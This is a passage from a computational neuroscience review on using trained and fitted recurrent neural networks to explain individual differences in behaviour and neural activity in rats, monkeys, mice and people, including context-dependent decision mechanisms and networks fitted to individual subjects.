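The third model fitted the noisy networks best, even though every unit received noise of constant size. The researchers found the same pattern inside the networks, where more of the noise fell along the direction that separates the two choices when the activity had moved further along it. Networks trained without noise did not show this pattern when the researchers added noise afterwards, so training with noise must have shaped the weights to produce it.

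#### Removing the noise

Findling and Wyart switched off the noise after training, leaving the weights unchanged, to test whether the noise itself still mattered. The networks then took longer to adapt when payouts switched, so the noise had been helping them adapt as well as leading training to better weights. But networks trained on switching payouts performed better without noise, so it helped only in conditions the networks had not been trained on.

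A second task gave a similar result. Networks learned how well each of eight cues predicted the correct action, then combined sequences of different cues. Noisy networks chose correctly on 87% of trials, compared with 92% for ideal inference, while noise-free networks relied on the first cue alone. Switching off the noise again reduced accuracy. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) likewise concludes that networks can learn to use training noise as part of their computation. Testing a network without its training noise may therefore yield different behavioural parameters.

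#### The correlation that is still missing

The fitted noise fraction ζ had a median of 0.20 across the noisy networks, with half of them between 0.18 and 0.23. For 198 people who performed a similar task online, the median was 0.37 and the middle half ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. This range is six times as wide as the networks', though part of the width must be estimation error, since each person made only 144 choices. Networks trained with different seeds but the same noise level evidently vary much less in ζ than people do.

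Findling and Wyart compared groups of networks and averaged the internal measure over the 50 networks, but did not test whether networks with a higher ζ also have internal noise that increases more steeply with update size. Both numbers are available for each network, so this test would need no further training, but with 50 networks it could detect only correlations above about 0.28. Training networks at several noise levels would produce a wider range of ζ. The relation would then have to be tested among networks with the same noise level, since more noise in the units could by itself raise both numbers.

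## Tests against animals that solve the same task differently

In Findling and Wyart's study, the fitted noise fraction varied six times as widely across people as across networks. Networks trained alike may therefore show only part of the variation among brains, and a correlation across networks may not hold across animals. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, tested such a relation in rats. They used theory to predict which feature of a rat's behaviour would vary with which feature of its brain activity, checked the prediction in artificial networks, and then measured both features in seven rats.

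### The pulse task

In each trial, a rat heard about 50 very short tones, or pulses, at random times over 1.3 seconds. Each pulse came from a speaker on the left or right and had a low (6.5 kHz) or high (14 kHz) frequency. A cue before the pulses indicated whether location or frequency mattered. In the location context, the rat had to turn towards the side that played more pulses. In the frequency context, it had to turn right if more pulses were high and left if more were low. The same train of pulses could therefore require opposite responses in the two contexts.

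Most rats learned the task in two to five months, and an automated procedure made it practical to train many of them. After training, their choices depended mainly on the relevant feature. Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal regions in 199 sessions with seven rats. Five rats had electrodes in the frontal orienting fields and two had them in the medial prefrontal cortex. Silencing the frontal orienting fields in three rats impaired performance, so the task depends on that region.

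During the train of pulses, the part of the recorded activity that predicted the rat's choice moved along an almost straight line, which Pagan and colleagues call the choice axis. The choice axes for the two contexts differed by only 1.6° on average. Irrelevant pulses also changed the activity, so the brain had not simply blocked them before they reached frontal cortex.

### How far a pulse moves the decision

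A rat counting pulses must remember its running total between them. Pagan and colleagues therefore assume that the choice axis is a line attractor, like the ones in networks trained on running totals. In continuous time, movement along such a line has an eigenvalue of 0, and the other eigenvalues have negative real parts.

Let ρ be a vector of length 1 along the line, and let i be the displacement that a pulse causes. We can write i as a sum of the eigenvectors of the dynamics:

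i = e₀ρ + e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + …

Each coefficient then changes independently, as eⱼ(t) = eⱼ(0) exp(λⱼt). Since λ₀ = 0, e₀ stays constant while the other terms decay to zero, so the pulse's lasting effect on the decision is e₀.

The selection vector s extracts this number. It is the left eigenvector with eigenvalue 0, which makes it perpendicular to every eigenvector except ρ, and its length is set so that s·ρ = 1. (The dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds the results.) Taking the dot product of s with both sides of the equation gives

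s·i = e₀

The input vector i describes the pulse's initial effect on the circuit, and s describes how the circuit's own dynamics turn that effect into a lasting change. Pagan and colleagues give an example with ρ = (1, 0), s = (1, −1) and i = (1, 0.8). The pulse first moves the state 1 unit along the choice axis, but the state slides back as it returns to the line and ends only 0.2 units from where it started. With the same s, a much larger pulse of (5, 5) would have no lasting effect. Neither the size of a neural response nor its initial push along the choice axis is enough to predict its influence on the choice.

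### Three ways to ignore a pulse

To solve the task, s·i must be larger when a feature is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Let s̄ and ī be the averages of each vector over the two contexts, and let Δs and Δi be the differences (relevant minus irrelevant). The effect of a pulse is then (s̄ + Δs/2)·(ī + Δi/2) in the relevant context and (s̄ − Δs/2)·(ī − Δi/2) in the irrelevant one. After subtracting the second from the first, the terms s̄·ī and Δs·Δi/4 cancel, which leaves

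Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

Splitting Δi into a part parallel to the choice axis and a part perpendicular to it gives three components:

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi∥ + s̄·Δi⊥ + Δs·ī

Pagan and colleagues call the first component direct input modulation, because context changes how far the pulse itself pushes the state along the choice axis. The second is indirect input modulation, in which context changes the push in other directions, and this affects the choice only as the state returns to the line. The third is selection vector modulation, in which the pulse may have the same initial effect in both contexts, but the circuit's dynamics then act on it differently.

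The table gives a small example of each, with the choice axis along (1, 0). The last two columns show how far apart a relevant and an irrelevant pulse leave the state on that axis.

| Mechanism | s, relevant | s, irrelevant | i, relevant | i, irrelevant | Difference at first | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
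| Indirect input modulation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Selection vector modulation | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

In all three networks, a relevant pulse ultimately moves the decision by 1 and an irrelevant pulse by 0. They therefore solve the task equally well, although only the second network blocks irrelevant pulses entirely.

The mechanisms differ in where context could act in the brain. Selection vector modulation requires a change within the decision circuit, whereas input modulation could come from sensory areas or the pathways from them to the circuit.

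Most networks will use a mixture of mechanisms. If we express each component as a percentage of the total, we can plot a network as a point in a triangle whose corners represent the pure mechanisms. Each network has one point for location and another for frequency, because it can use different mixtures for the two features.

Pagan and colleagues say the triangle covers every solution in which the choice axis has the same direction in both contexts. This is true only if none of the components is negative. For example, with s = (1, 1) in both contexts, a relevant pulse of (2, −1) and an irrelevant pulse of (0, 0) also have final effects of 1 and 0. The equation still holds for this network, but its components are 200% direct and −100% indirect input modulation, which puts it outside the triangle.

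If the choice axis rotates between contexts, as other researchers found in monkey parietal cortex, Pagan and colleagues need a fourth component, and the triangle becomes a tetrahedron. In their rats the axis rotated only slightly, which justifies using the simpler, three-component version.

### From neural timing to choices

Because s·ρ = 1 in both contexts, the direct component equals the change in the pulse's initial push along the choice axis. Its share of the total is therefore the difference between contexts just after a pulse, divided by the final difference. The whole difference is present immediately under pure direct modulation, but under either of the other mechanisms it starts at zero and grows as the state returns to the line.

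Let D(u) be the difference between contexts in neural activity along the choice axis at time u after a pulse, and suppose the rat commits to a choice at time T. A pulse at time t has only T − t to take effect, so the difference between contexts in its influence on the choice should be D(T − t). Plotted against pulse time, the behavioural difference should therefore look like the neural difference reversed in time.

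Suppose D(u) rises as 1 − exp(−u/0.3), with time in seconds. A pulse 1.2 seconds before the choice then has 98% of its full contextual difference, while one 0.1 seconds before has only 28%. Such a rat would ignore early irrelevant pulses, but late irrelevant pulses would sway it nearly as much as late relevant ones. A rat that relied on direct input modulation would treat early and late pulses alike.

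The prediction assumes that the choice depends on position along the choice axis, and that a pulse has the same effect regardless of when it occurs or what came before it. Pagan and colleagues report data that support the second assumption.

To measure the neural difference, they used regression to estimate each neuron's average response to each type of pulse in each context. For each rat, they combined the responses of all neurons, calculated the movement along the choice axis, and subtracted the movement in the irrelevant context from that in the relevant one. The slope of a line fitted to this difference summarises how gradually the contexts separate.

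For behaviour, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with a separate weight for the evidence in each of 26 time bins, again subtracted one context's weights from the other's, and took the slope. This behavioural slope is the fitted parameter, and the neural slope is the internal property that should vary with it. They estimated the neural slope from pulses in the first half of the train and the behavioural slope from pulses in the second half, so that the same chance fluctuations would not affect both.

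### Seven rats and fourteen points

Pagan and colleagues had 14 pairs of slopes, from seven rats and two features. The correlation was −0.73 (p < 0.01). The theory predicts a negative correlation because a neural difference that grows after each pulse should produce a behavioural difference that shrinks towards the end of the train. The measured correlation corresponds to 53% of the variance, far more than the unit counts explained in the flash-and-click networks.

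However, the estimate is imprecise. If all 14 points were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.91 to −0.33. The correlation was −0.71 for location alone and for frequency alone, but with only seven points each, the interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.09 and neither result is significant at p < 0.05.

The sample size is better treated as 14 if a rat's slopes for the two features are unrelated, and as 7 if they are closely similar. Pagan and colleagues saw no sign that a rat's slope for location predicted its slope for frequency, which favours 14, but with seven rats only a correlation above 0.75 would have been significant. They also had behavioural slopes from 18 rats, which allow a stronger test, but even that could miss a correlation below about 0.47. Pooling the features did not create the main correlation, which is about as strong within each feature.

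The precision of the neural slopes also varies greatly between rats, because one rat contributed 2,047 neurons and another only 54. This random error would normally weaken a correlation, so it is unlikely to explain the finding. The small number of rats is a greater concern. If the true correlation were −0.5, a study with seven points would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 29 independent points.

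Recording from 29 rats would take a lot of work, but measuring behaviour is easier. Researchers could train many rats, calculate their behavioural slopes, and record from those at the two ends of the range. Seven rats chosen this way would provide a more powerful test than seven chosen without regard to slope, although the resulting correlation would overestimate the population correlation.

The recordings also do not distinguish indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation. Both start with no difference between contexts, so the neural slope measures only how much a rat relies on direct input modulation. Separating the other two would require an estimate of the selection vector in each context, which Pagan and colleagues could not obtain from their data.

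### Trained networks near one corner

Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 RNNs of 100 tanh units on the task, each from different random starting weights. All reached high accuracy, and most ended up near the selection vector modulation corner of the triangle.

This agrees with an influential earlier study by Mante and colleagues, who trained networks on a visual version of the task for monkeys and concluded that they used selection vector modulation. But the method in that study could not have given any other answer. A unit's state can be described by its total input x or by its activity r = tanh(x). Pagan and colleagues show that, near a fixed point, the two descriptions give

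τ dx/dt = −x + WDx + i

τ dr/dt = −r + DWr + Di

Here x and r are deviations from their values at the fixed point, W contains the recurrent weights, and D contains the slope of tanh for each unit. The context cue changes D by shifting units to steeper or flatter parts of the tanh curve. A unit with a total input of 0 has a slope of 1, while one with a total input of 1.5 has a slope of 0.18, so the same pulse changes the second unit's activity less than a fifth as much.

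In the first equation, D does not multiply the pulse i, so any effect of context has to appear as selection vector modulation. In the second, D multiplies both the recurrent weights and the pulse, and all three mechanisms can appear. Both equations describe the same network, so its position in the triangle is defined only for a particular choice of coordinates. Shares from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same coordinates.

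#### Building the other solutions

To obtain networks elsewhere in the triangle, Pagan and colleagues changed the input weights of trained ones:

1. Find the fixed points, selection vectors and unit slopes in both contexts.
2. Write each of the three components as a dot product between the unknown input weights and a known vector.
3. Choose input weights that make the unwanted components zero and give irrelevant pulses no lasting effect.
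4. Mix the resulting input weights to obtain any combination of mechanisms.

This works because the recurrent weights and the context cue determine s and D near the fixed point, and the input weights for the pulses affect neither. Each feature has 100 input weights, which must meet only a few requirements, so many choices of weights remain.

Networks ranging from 0% to 100% direct input modulation had similar psychometric curves. Their average activity over whole trials also resembled the recordings from rats and monkeys, so neither measure could identify the mechanism. Their responses to single pulses distinguished them. Across 30 of these networks, the neural and behavioural slopes were tightly correlated in the predicted direction.

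The 30 networks are a good check of the theory and the measurements because the researchers knew the correct answer for each. The researchers also chose how much the share of direct input modulation varied, so these networks provide little evidence about natural variation. That share presumably varies much less among the 1,000 trained networks, which would make the same correlation harder to detect.

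The rats' neural slopes, by contrast, varied widely. This variation is the most useful contribution of the animal data, because researchers with only the trained networks might have concluded that selection vector modulation is close to universal for this task and that the speed of neural separation is unlikely to explain differences in behaviour. The theory showed that other solutions exist, and the recordings showed that rats differ in a way that most trained networks do not.

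Part of the discrepancy may come from how the networks were trained. Pagan and colleagues trained them with a time constant τ of 10 ms, then raised it to 100 ms in later analyses to match the recordings, which made the dynamics ten times slower. A difference between contexts that takes 300 ms to develop in the analysed network would have taken only 30 ms during training, so slow and fast solutions would have made almost the same choices. Training networks with the longer time constant would show whether they favour direct input modulation more.

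### How connectivity limits the mechanism

The structure of the recurrent weights also affects which mechanisms a network can use. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) studies this in low-rank networks, whose recurrent weight matrix is a sum of a few rank-one matrices. A rank-one network of N units has only one, J = mnᵀ/N, where m and n are vectors with one entry per unit.

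Near a fixed point, the recurrent part of a rank-one network's dynamics is DJ = (Dm)nᵀ/N. Context changes D, and therefore Dm, but not n. Since n is the left eigenvector of this matrix, the selection vector always points along n. Rank-one networks therefore cannot use selection vector modulation. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 of them with 512 units each, and all solved the task through input modulation.

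For selection vector modulation, the signal needs an intermediate step between the input and the decision. Let A be the strength of the direct path from input to decision, B the strength from input to the intermediate step, and C the strength from there to the decision. The total effect of a pulse is A + BC, and the difference between contexts is

ΔA + ΔB C̄ + B̄ ΔC

The first two terms are input modulation and the last is selection vector modulation. If A = 0, B = 1 in both contexts, and C switches from 1 to 0 when the feature becomes irrelevant, the network uses only selection vector modulation. If C stays at 1 and B switches instead, the total is the same but the mechanism is input modulation. Zhang and colleagues built rank-three networks that use only selection vector modulation and confirmed that they perform the task.

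A signal that passes through an intermediate step arrives later. One time constant after a pulse, the direct path has delivered 63% of its final effect and the two-step path only 26%. This difference in timing cannot reliably separate the mechanisms that Pagan and colleagues could not distinguish in rats, because input modulation can also act on the two-step path, by changing B, and then it has the same timing as selection vector modulation.

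Zhang and colleagues next analysed 3,892 networks trained without any limit on rank. They measured the dimension of each network's recurrent weights as Σσⱼ²/σ₁², where the singular values σⱼ are the strengths of the patterns that make up the matrix and σ₁ is the largest. Three patterns of equal strength give a dimension of 3, and strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 1.2. The rank correlation between this dimension and the share of selection vector modulation was 0.92. That share had a similar correlation, 0.90, with a measure based only on activity, which was how much of the response to pulses lay in additional patterns that rose and faded before the choice.

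These correlations are much stronger than any between unit counts and behaviour, but they relate internal properties to one another rather than to behaviour. The activity measure can also fail. Zhang and colleagues disrupted it by adding activity that had no role in the task, and they built two networks with different mechanisms but identical activity. They warn that the measure may not work well in real brains, which probably have a lot of activity unrelated to the task, and suggest combining recordings with perturbations and data on connections.

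Their results suggest another reason why the networks of Pagan and colleagues were so alike. Those networks started with random recurrent weights, which for 100 units have a dimension of about 25 by this measure. If training changed the weights only moderately, the dimension would have stayed high and favoured selection vector modulation. Starting with much weaker recurrent weights, or strengthening feature learning, might produce networks in other parts of the triangle. The networks may therefore cluster in one corner because of how they were trained, rather than because of gradient descent in general.

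### Two monkeys with different geometries

Pagan and colleagues used a theory to choose which aspect of behaviour to measure. In *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, the researchers instead found an unexpected neural difference between two monkeys and then looked for a difference in behaviour.

The monkeys chose between two targets according to one of four pictures. A vertical grey rectangle or a yellow square meant the monkey should repeat its previous choice, and a horizontal grey rectangle or a purple square meant it should switch. Both monkeys had the same high accuracy. The recordings covered 289 dorsolateral prefrontal neurons in one monkey and 262 in the other, of which 205 and 188 had enough trials to analyse.

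The geometry differed mainly in how well a classifier generalised to new conditions. For example, the researchers could train it to distinguish "stay" from "switch" using only rectangles and test it on squares. Success would mean that the activity separates the two rules in the same direction whatever the shape. A classifier trained and tested on all four pictures could succeed even if the direction changed with shape, because it could learn a separate response for each picture.

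While the picture was on the screen, this kind of generalisation was best for shape in the first monkey and for the rule in the second. In the first monkey, the rule could be decoded from the activity but generalised only after the picture disappeared. In the second, shape did not generalise. Some of the first monkey's neurons came from an area not sampled in the second, but comparing decoding accuracy in only the shared area gave similar results.

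The researchers then reanalysed the behaviour and found that the two monkeys also had different patterns of reaction times, consistent with one grouping the pictures by shape and the other by rule. With only two animals, this agreement between behaviour and geometry is weak evidence for a general relation. Any two measures that differ between two individuals correlate at exactly 1 or −1, so many other differences between these monkeys would have matched the geometry just as well.

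The researchers therefore also trained multiple RNNs on the task, each with different starting weights and a different trial sequence, and stopped each one when it reached a set level of performance. Networks that reached this level early had a geometry like the first monkey's, and networks that took longer had one like the second monkey's. The networks' reaction times followed the same patterns as the monkeys'.

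The networks suggest that the monkeys may differ because they had different amounts of effective training. Training time could also cause both the differences in geometry and the differences in reaction time. Comparing networks trained for the same length of time would show whether geometry and reaction time are still related.

### Mice that learn different associations

Individual animals often differ greatly when they first learn a task, as Pan-Vazquez, Sanchez Araujo and colleagues (2024) note in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*. In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) followed such differences from the first day of training. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the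 left or right of a screen. Thirty of the mice reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days.

Some mice learned to respond to patterns on both sides, while others used only one side. For instance, a mouse might turn one way whenever it saw a pattern on the right and the other way whenever it did not. Since every ordinary trial had exactly one pattern, this strategy could be just as accurate as using both sides. The mice that used one side had psychometric curves that were steep on that side and flat on the other, so separate slopes for left and right describe them better than a single slope would.

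A mouse's early behaviour predicted which strategy it would use weeks later. In the first days, the mice ignored the patterns but often preferred one direction. Mice that preferred the left early on later developed a steeper slope on the left, and likewise for the right. According to a comparison of models, the early preference probably came from an initial tendency combined with chance differences in which choices had been rewarded. The random seed has a similar role in an artificial network.

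Liebana and colleagues also measured the release of dopamine, a chemical that contributes to learning from reward, in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region. During training, dopamine began to respond to patterns on the side that a mouse used but not to those on the side it ignored. This held even on days when the mouse was equally accurate for both sides, so the dopamine response followed each mouse's strategy and not simply its chance of a reward. When the researchers artificially changed dopamine release, they also altered what the mice learned.

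#### Why small early differences can grow

To explain these paths, Liebana and colleagues used a deep neural network that learns from reward. They attribute its changes of strategy to a series of saddle points, which are settings of the weights at which learning almost stops before the network moves on to a better strategy. These differ from saddles in the network's activity, such as those between two memories.

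The one-unit network with output abx and target ab = 2 illustrates this. If a and b are both zero, slightly changing either one alone has no effect on the output, so gradient descent leaves both at zero. If both are slightly positive, each makes the other grow, slowly at first and then faster. If two associations learn this way, one starting with a = b = 0.2 and the other with a = b = 0.1, then ab is only about 0.4 for the second when it reaches 1 for the first. If each association instead had a single weight, starting at 0.04 for the first and 0.01 for the second, the second weight would have reached 0.98 by the time the first reached 1.

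In a network with more than one layer, a small initial advantage can thus let one association dominate for a long time. Since one association is enough for high accuracy in the mouse task, there may then be little pressure to learn the other. Liebana and colleagues found that standard reinforcement-learning models without multiple layers could not explain the mice's learning. They also found that their deep network needed separate teaching signals for different associations to reproduce the dopamine results.

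Behavioural evidence from 40 mice is much stronger than evidence from two or seven animals. But the link between early preference and later strategy applies to the mice that learned. Mice that failed to learn despite completing enough trials also had early preferences, but never developed a slope on either side. A model of individual learning should also explain why some animals with an early preference stay at that stage.

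## Networks fitted to individual people and animals

Liebana and colleagues used a deep network to explain how small early differences lead mice to different strategies. Researchers can also fit a separate network to each animal or person, training it to predict the subject's next choice from earlier choices and rewards, so that differences between the networks reflect differences between the subjects.

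### One network per subject or one for everybody

Early work of this kind fitted networks to groups, and such networks cannot show how the members of a group differ. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) studied 34 healthy people, 34 with depression and 33 with bipolar disorder, who pressed one of two buttons for occasional snacks. They trained recurrent networks on the pooled choices of each group, froze the weights and let the networks perform the task. The networks reproduced an unexpected habit of the healthy people and those with depression, who were less likely to repeat a choice after a reward. A standard Rescorla–Wagner learner cannot produce this habit at any learning rate, because a reward always raises the value of the chosen action.

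Researchers can give a shared network a code for each subject, a short list of numbers that it learns along with its weights. Data from other subjects can then help fit a subject with few trials. Researchers can also correlate the codes with behavioural parameters across subjects. However, all the codes come from one training run, and another run might arrange them differently. A correlation across independently trained networks requires a separate network for each subject.

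Fitting a separate network to each subject takes a lot of data. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that their networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject to predict choices better than standard models. To reduce this number, they trained a large "teacher" network on all subjects' choices, with a code identifying each subject, then trained a small "student" network for each subject to match the teacher's choice probabilities. In one mouse task, the students outperformed the best standard model with 350 trials per animal, while networks trained without a teacher needed 3,000.

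The students have separate weights but are not fully independent, because an error in the teacher can affect all of them. If the teacher underestimates how much people differ, the students probably will too. Repeating the procedure with several teachers would show how much this matters.

#### How one network can adapt to each person

A shared network can also adapt to individuals without any code. Suppose half the people in a data set repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. For an unknown person, the best initial prediction is a 70% chance of repeating. After five repeats in a row, Bayes' rule gives a 95% probability that the person belongs to the first half, and the best prediction rises to 88%. A recurrent network can learn to make such adjustments because its state can store evidence about the person as well as about the rewards, so its weights don't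 need to change from person to person.

*Excessive flexibility?* calls this individual difference tracking and demonstrates it in networks fitted to a whole population. It warns that this ability complicates using networks as benchmarks for behavioural models. A Rescorla–Wagner learner with one set of parameters for everyone cannot adapt to each person, so a network might predict choices better because it adapts to the individual, even if the simpler model describes learning correctly.

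This may explain part of the network's advantage whenever researchers fit both models to some people and test them on others. Dezfouli and colleagues tested their models this way, as did Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues in their study of 862 people. Fitting both models separately to each person would be a fairer comparison. Individual difference tracking has the same limitation for a population study as subject codes, because it represents individuals as different states of a single trained network.

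### Reading a learning rate from a one-unit network

The networks that Li and colleagues fitted to animals had as few as one unit. With one unit, the network's state is fully described by its current preference, which they express as the log odds of choosing A over B:

L = ln[P(A) / P(B)]

L is 0 when both choices are equally likely, positive when the network prefers A and negative when it prefers B. For each trial, they plot the change in preference, ΔL, against the preference before it, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome.

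A Rescorla–Wagner learner with learning rate α = 0.3 and inverse temperature β = 2 shows how to read the plot. To describe its state with one number, suppose the value of B is always the negative of the value of A. Then L = β[Q(A) − Q(B)] = 4Q(A). A rewarded choice of A moves Q(A) 30% of the way to 1, and therefore moves L 30% of the way to 4:

ΔL = 0.3(4 − L)

An unrewarded choice moves L 30% of the way to 0, and a rewarded choice of B moves L 30% of the way to −4.

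| Preference L before the outcome | ΔL after A is rewarded | ΔL after no reward | ΔL after B is rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +2.4 | +1.2 | 0 |
| 0 | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.2 | −2.4 |

The plot has three parallel lines with slope −0.3, which is the negative of the learning rate. Each line crosses zero at a fixed point, the preference the learner reaches if the same outcome keeps recurring. The new preference equals 0.7L plus a constant, so the eigenvalue at each fixed point is 0.7, or one minus the learning rate.

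A Bayesian learner whose model accounts for occasional switches in which option is better would produce a different plot. It treats an unrewarded choice of A like a rewarded choice of B, so it has no fixed point at indifference. Its preference changes only slightly when one outcome contradicts a strong belief, whereas the Rescorla–Wagner learner's preference changes most in that case.

A network's plot can also have curved lines, so no single learning rate describes it. If the slope is −0.5 near indifference and −0.1 when the preference is strong, a fitted Rescorla–Wagner model would return a value in between, depending on which preferences the animal had most often. Two animals with the same curve could have different fitted learning rates because one spent more time near indifference.

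### What the small networks revealed about animals

Li and colleagues analysed choices by monkeys, rats and mice in three reward-learning tasks. They divided the trials into ten blocks, used eight for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing, and then rotated the blocks through these roles. Testing on held-out trials matters here because a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 weights, while the standard models have 2 to 10 parameters.

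The networks predicted choices more accurately than over 30 standard models and variants. Two units were enough for the simpler tasks, and four were best for the hardest one. Li and colleagues also fitted networks to simulated learners, a test similar to parameter recovery. The networks predicted the learners' choices as well as the model that generated them, and the best network had the same number of state variables as that model.

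The one-unit network fitted to the choices of a monkey whose better option switched from time to time mostly resembled a Rescorla–Wagner learner. Unrewarded choices moved it towards indifference, and unexpected rewards caused large changes. But its lines were curved, and its fixed points for the two rewarded choices were not symmetrical, indicating a bias that depended on reward. In a two-unit network, the chosen option's value drifted after an unrewarded choice towards the other option's value instead of towards zero. A standard model with this rule added predicted the monkey's choices almost as well as the network did.

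In the two-stage task, each action usually leads to one of two states but occasionally to the other, and each state has its own chance of reward. In networks fitted to several rats and mice, a reward after a rare transition shifted preference towards indifference rather than towards either action. Across animals, the strength of this effect correlated with performance (ρ = 0.62, p = 0.008). The p-value is consistent with a sample of 17 animals, the number of mice that performed a harder version of the task. If that was the sample size, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.85, so the correlation may be much weaker or stronger than 0.62.

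Li and colleagues also applied the teacher-student method to three tasks performed by 1,010, 918 and 1,961 people, with only 150 to 200 trials each. The best networks had 5 to 20 units, too many for a simple plot. For some of the smaller networks, the researchers used linear regression to estimate the change in each preference from the current preferences. This produces a few coefficients per person that other studies could compare with fitted parameters.

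### Fixed points of 641 people

*Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same approach for the horizon task, which tests how people balance exploring two slot machines against choosing the better one. In each game, a person sees four rewards and then makes either one or six free choices. The data set contains about 600,000 trials from 641 people. The researchers used a shared teacher to train a two-unit network for each person, with one unit for each machine.

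They then found the fixed point for each machine and reward size. If a person keeps choosing the left machine and receiving reward r, a learner with independent values settles at (r, 0). A learner that treats a gain for one machine as an equal loss for the other settles at (r, −r). As r varies, the fixed points for each machine form a line. The angle between the two machines' lines is 90° for the first learner and 180° for the second.

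Intermediate angles are also possible. If the unchosen machine's value settles at −k times the reward, the angle θ between the lines satisfies

cos θ = −2k / (1 + k²)

and k = 0.5 gives 143°. The fitted networks covered a range of angles, so a model that assumes either extreme would misdescribe many people. The networks also differed in how strongly preference increased with reward, and in the size of reward above which people favoured the machine they had just chosen.

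The angle is a good candidate for an internal property because it is a single number that varies between people. Xiong and colleagues plot it against a measure of how consistently each person chooses, but they do not report a correlation. The fixed points may also be an extrapolation for slow learners, because a person has seen only nine rewards before the last choice in a long game. If all nine came from the same machine and were equal, a learner with α = 0.3 would be 96% of the way to the fixed point, but one with α = 0.1 would be only 61%.

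### The cost of switching between tasks

Models can also be fitted to response times. In 2023, Paul Jaffe and three co-authors introduced task-DyVA, a method that trains a dynamical system to reproduce one person's sequence of response times. They fitted a separate model to each of 140 people who alternated between two tasks. People respond more slowly just after a switch, and the behavioural measure was this delay, called the switch cost.

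The internal property was the distance between the centres of the two regions of state space that the model used for the two tasks. Models with a larger distance tended to have a larger switch cost (r = 0.65, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.73), and distance accounted for 42% of the variance in switch cost. This is probably because the state has further to move when the task changes.

The correlation held at the stimulus noise level used in training and at twice that level, but fell to 0.24 at four times the training level and to about zero at five times. The sample included 20 people from each of seven age groups, and models of people in their eighties had more widely separated regions than those of most younger groups. If switch costs also increase with age, part of the correlation could come from pooling the age groups.

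Jaffe and his co-authors also trained 25 pairs of models, with both models in a pair trained on the same person's data. One model in each pair had a normal switch cost, averaging 112 ms, and the other had almost none. The models with almost no switch cost made more errors, which supports the idea that keeping the tasks apart prevents interference but makes switching slower. Another ten models, trained only to perform the tasks correctly, had no measurable switch cost, so studying this effect required fitting models to human data.

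### From images to response times

*An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) fitted networks to 75 people playing an online game. Players report the direction of a central bird and ignore the birds around it, called flankers. They are slower and less accurate when the flankers point in a different direction. This difference, called the congruency effect, varies in size from person to person.

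Each model joins an image-recognition network to the linear ballistic accumulator, a behavioural model in which four totals, one for each direction, rise at constant speeds towards a threshold. The first total to reach the threshold determines the response. If it starts at a and rises at speed d to the threshold b, the decision takes time (b − a)/d. The network calculates the average speeds from the image. The researchers fitted the network's weights together with the threshold, the range of starting points and the non-decision time. They had 25,000 trials per person and reserved 5,000 of these for testing.

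On the reserved trials, the models reproduced individual differences in behaviour well. The correlation between model and person was 0.99 for mean response time, 0.92 for the congruency effect in accuracy and 0.77 for the congruency effect in response time.

#### Alignment of targets and flankers

Jaffe and colleagues first tested whether models with smaller congruency effects contained less information about the flankers. They found a significant relation of this kind in only one layer. They then measured how closely the directions in activity space that encode the target align with those that encode the flankers, using the average cosine of the angles between the two sets of directions. This average is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

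Alignment might matter more than the amount of information. For example, suppose the network reads the target's direction along (1, 0). A flanker signal of (0.6, 0.8) has a length of 1 and shifts that reading by 0.6. A signal of (0, 1) also has a length of 1 but does not shift the reading.

From the fourth layer onwards, models with greater alignment had larger congruency effects in accuracy. Jaffe and colleagues show the coefficients only in a graph, but with 75 models and a correction for seven layers, a correlation had to reach about 0.3 to be significant. Alignment did not correlate significantly with the congruency effect in response time. The fitted speeds may explain the difference, because flankers slow responses mainly by lowering the speed for the correct direction and cause errors mainly by raising the speed for the flankers' direction. Correlating alignment with each speed would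 test this explanation. It would also relate an internal property to a quantity from the behavioural model, not just to a measure of behaviour.

Networks trained on the correct answers had less alignment and no congruency effect in accuracy. This fits the proposed mechanism, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

The models reproduce the number of errors players make but not when they occur. When flankers point the wrong way, people make more errors on fast trials, whereas the models make more on slow ones. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the image network's lack of dynamics, since people may gradually narrow their attention to the central bird. If so, alignment in the fitted network may explain the model's errors but not the person's.

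### Networks constrained by brain scans

The studies so far used a person's behaviour to shape the network. Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, used each person's brain scan instead. They analysed resting brain activity in 186 healthy people and 169 people with schizophrenia. For each person, they used the similarity of cortical regions' connections to place the regions along a scale from sensory areas to association areas, which combine many kinds of information. The length of this scale, called the gradient range, was about 0.4 standard deviations smaller in people with schizophrenia.

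They then trained a recurrent network for each person on working-memory tasks, with a penalty that pushed its weights towards a pattern derived from that person's gradient. Networks with a larger gradient range learned more efficiently and reached a lower final error. They also had smaller maximum eigenvalues at the fixed points they used during the memory delay, so those states were more stable.

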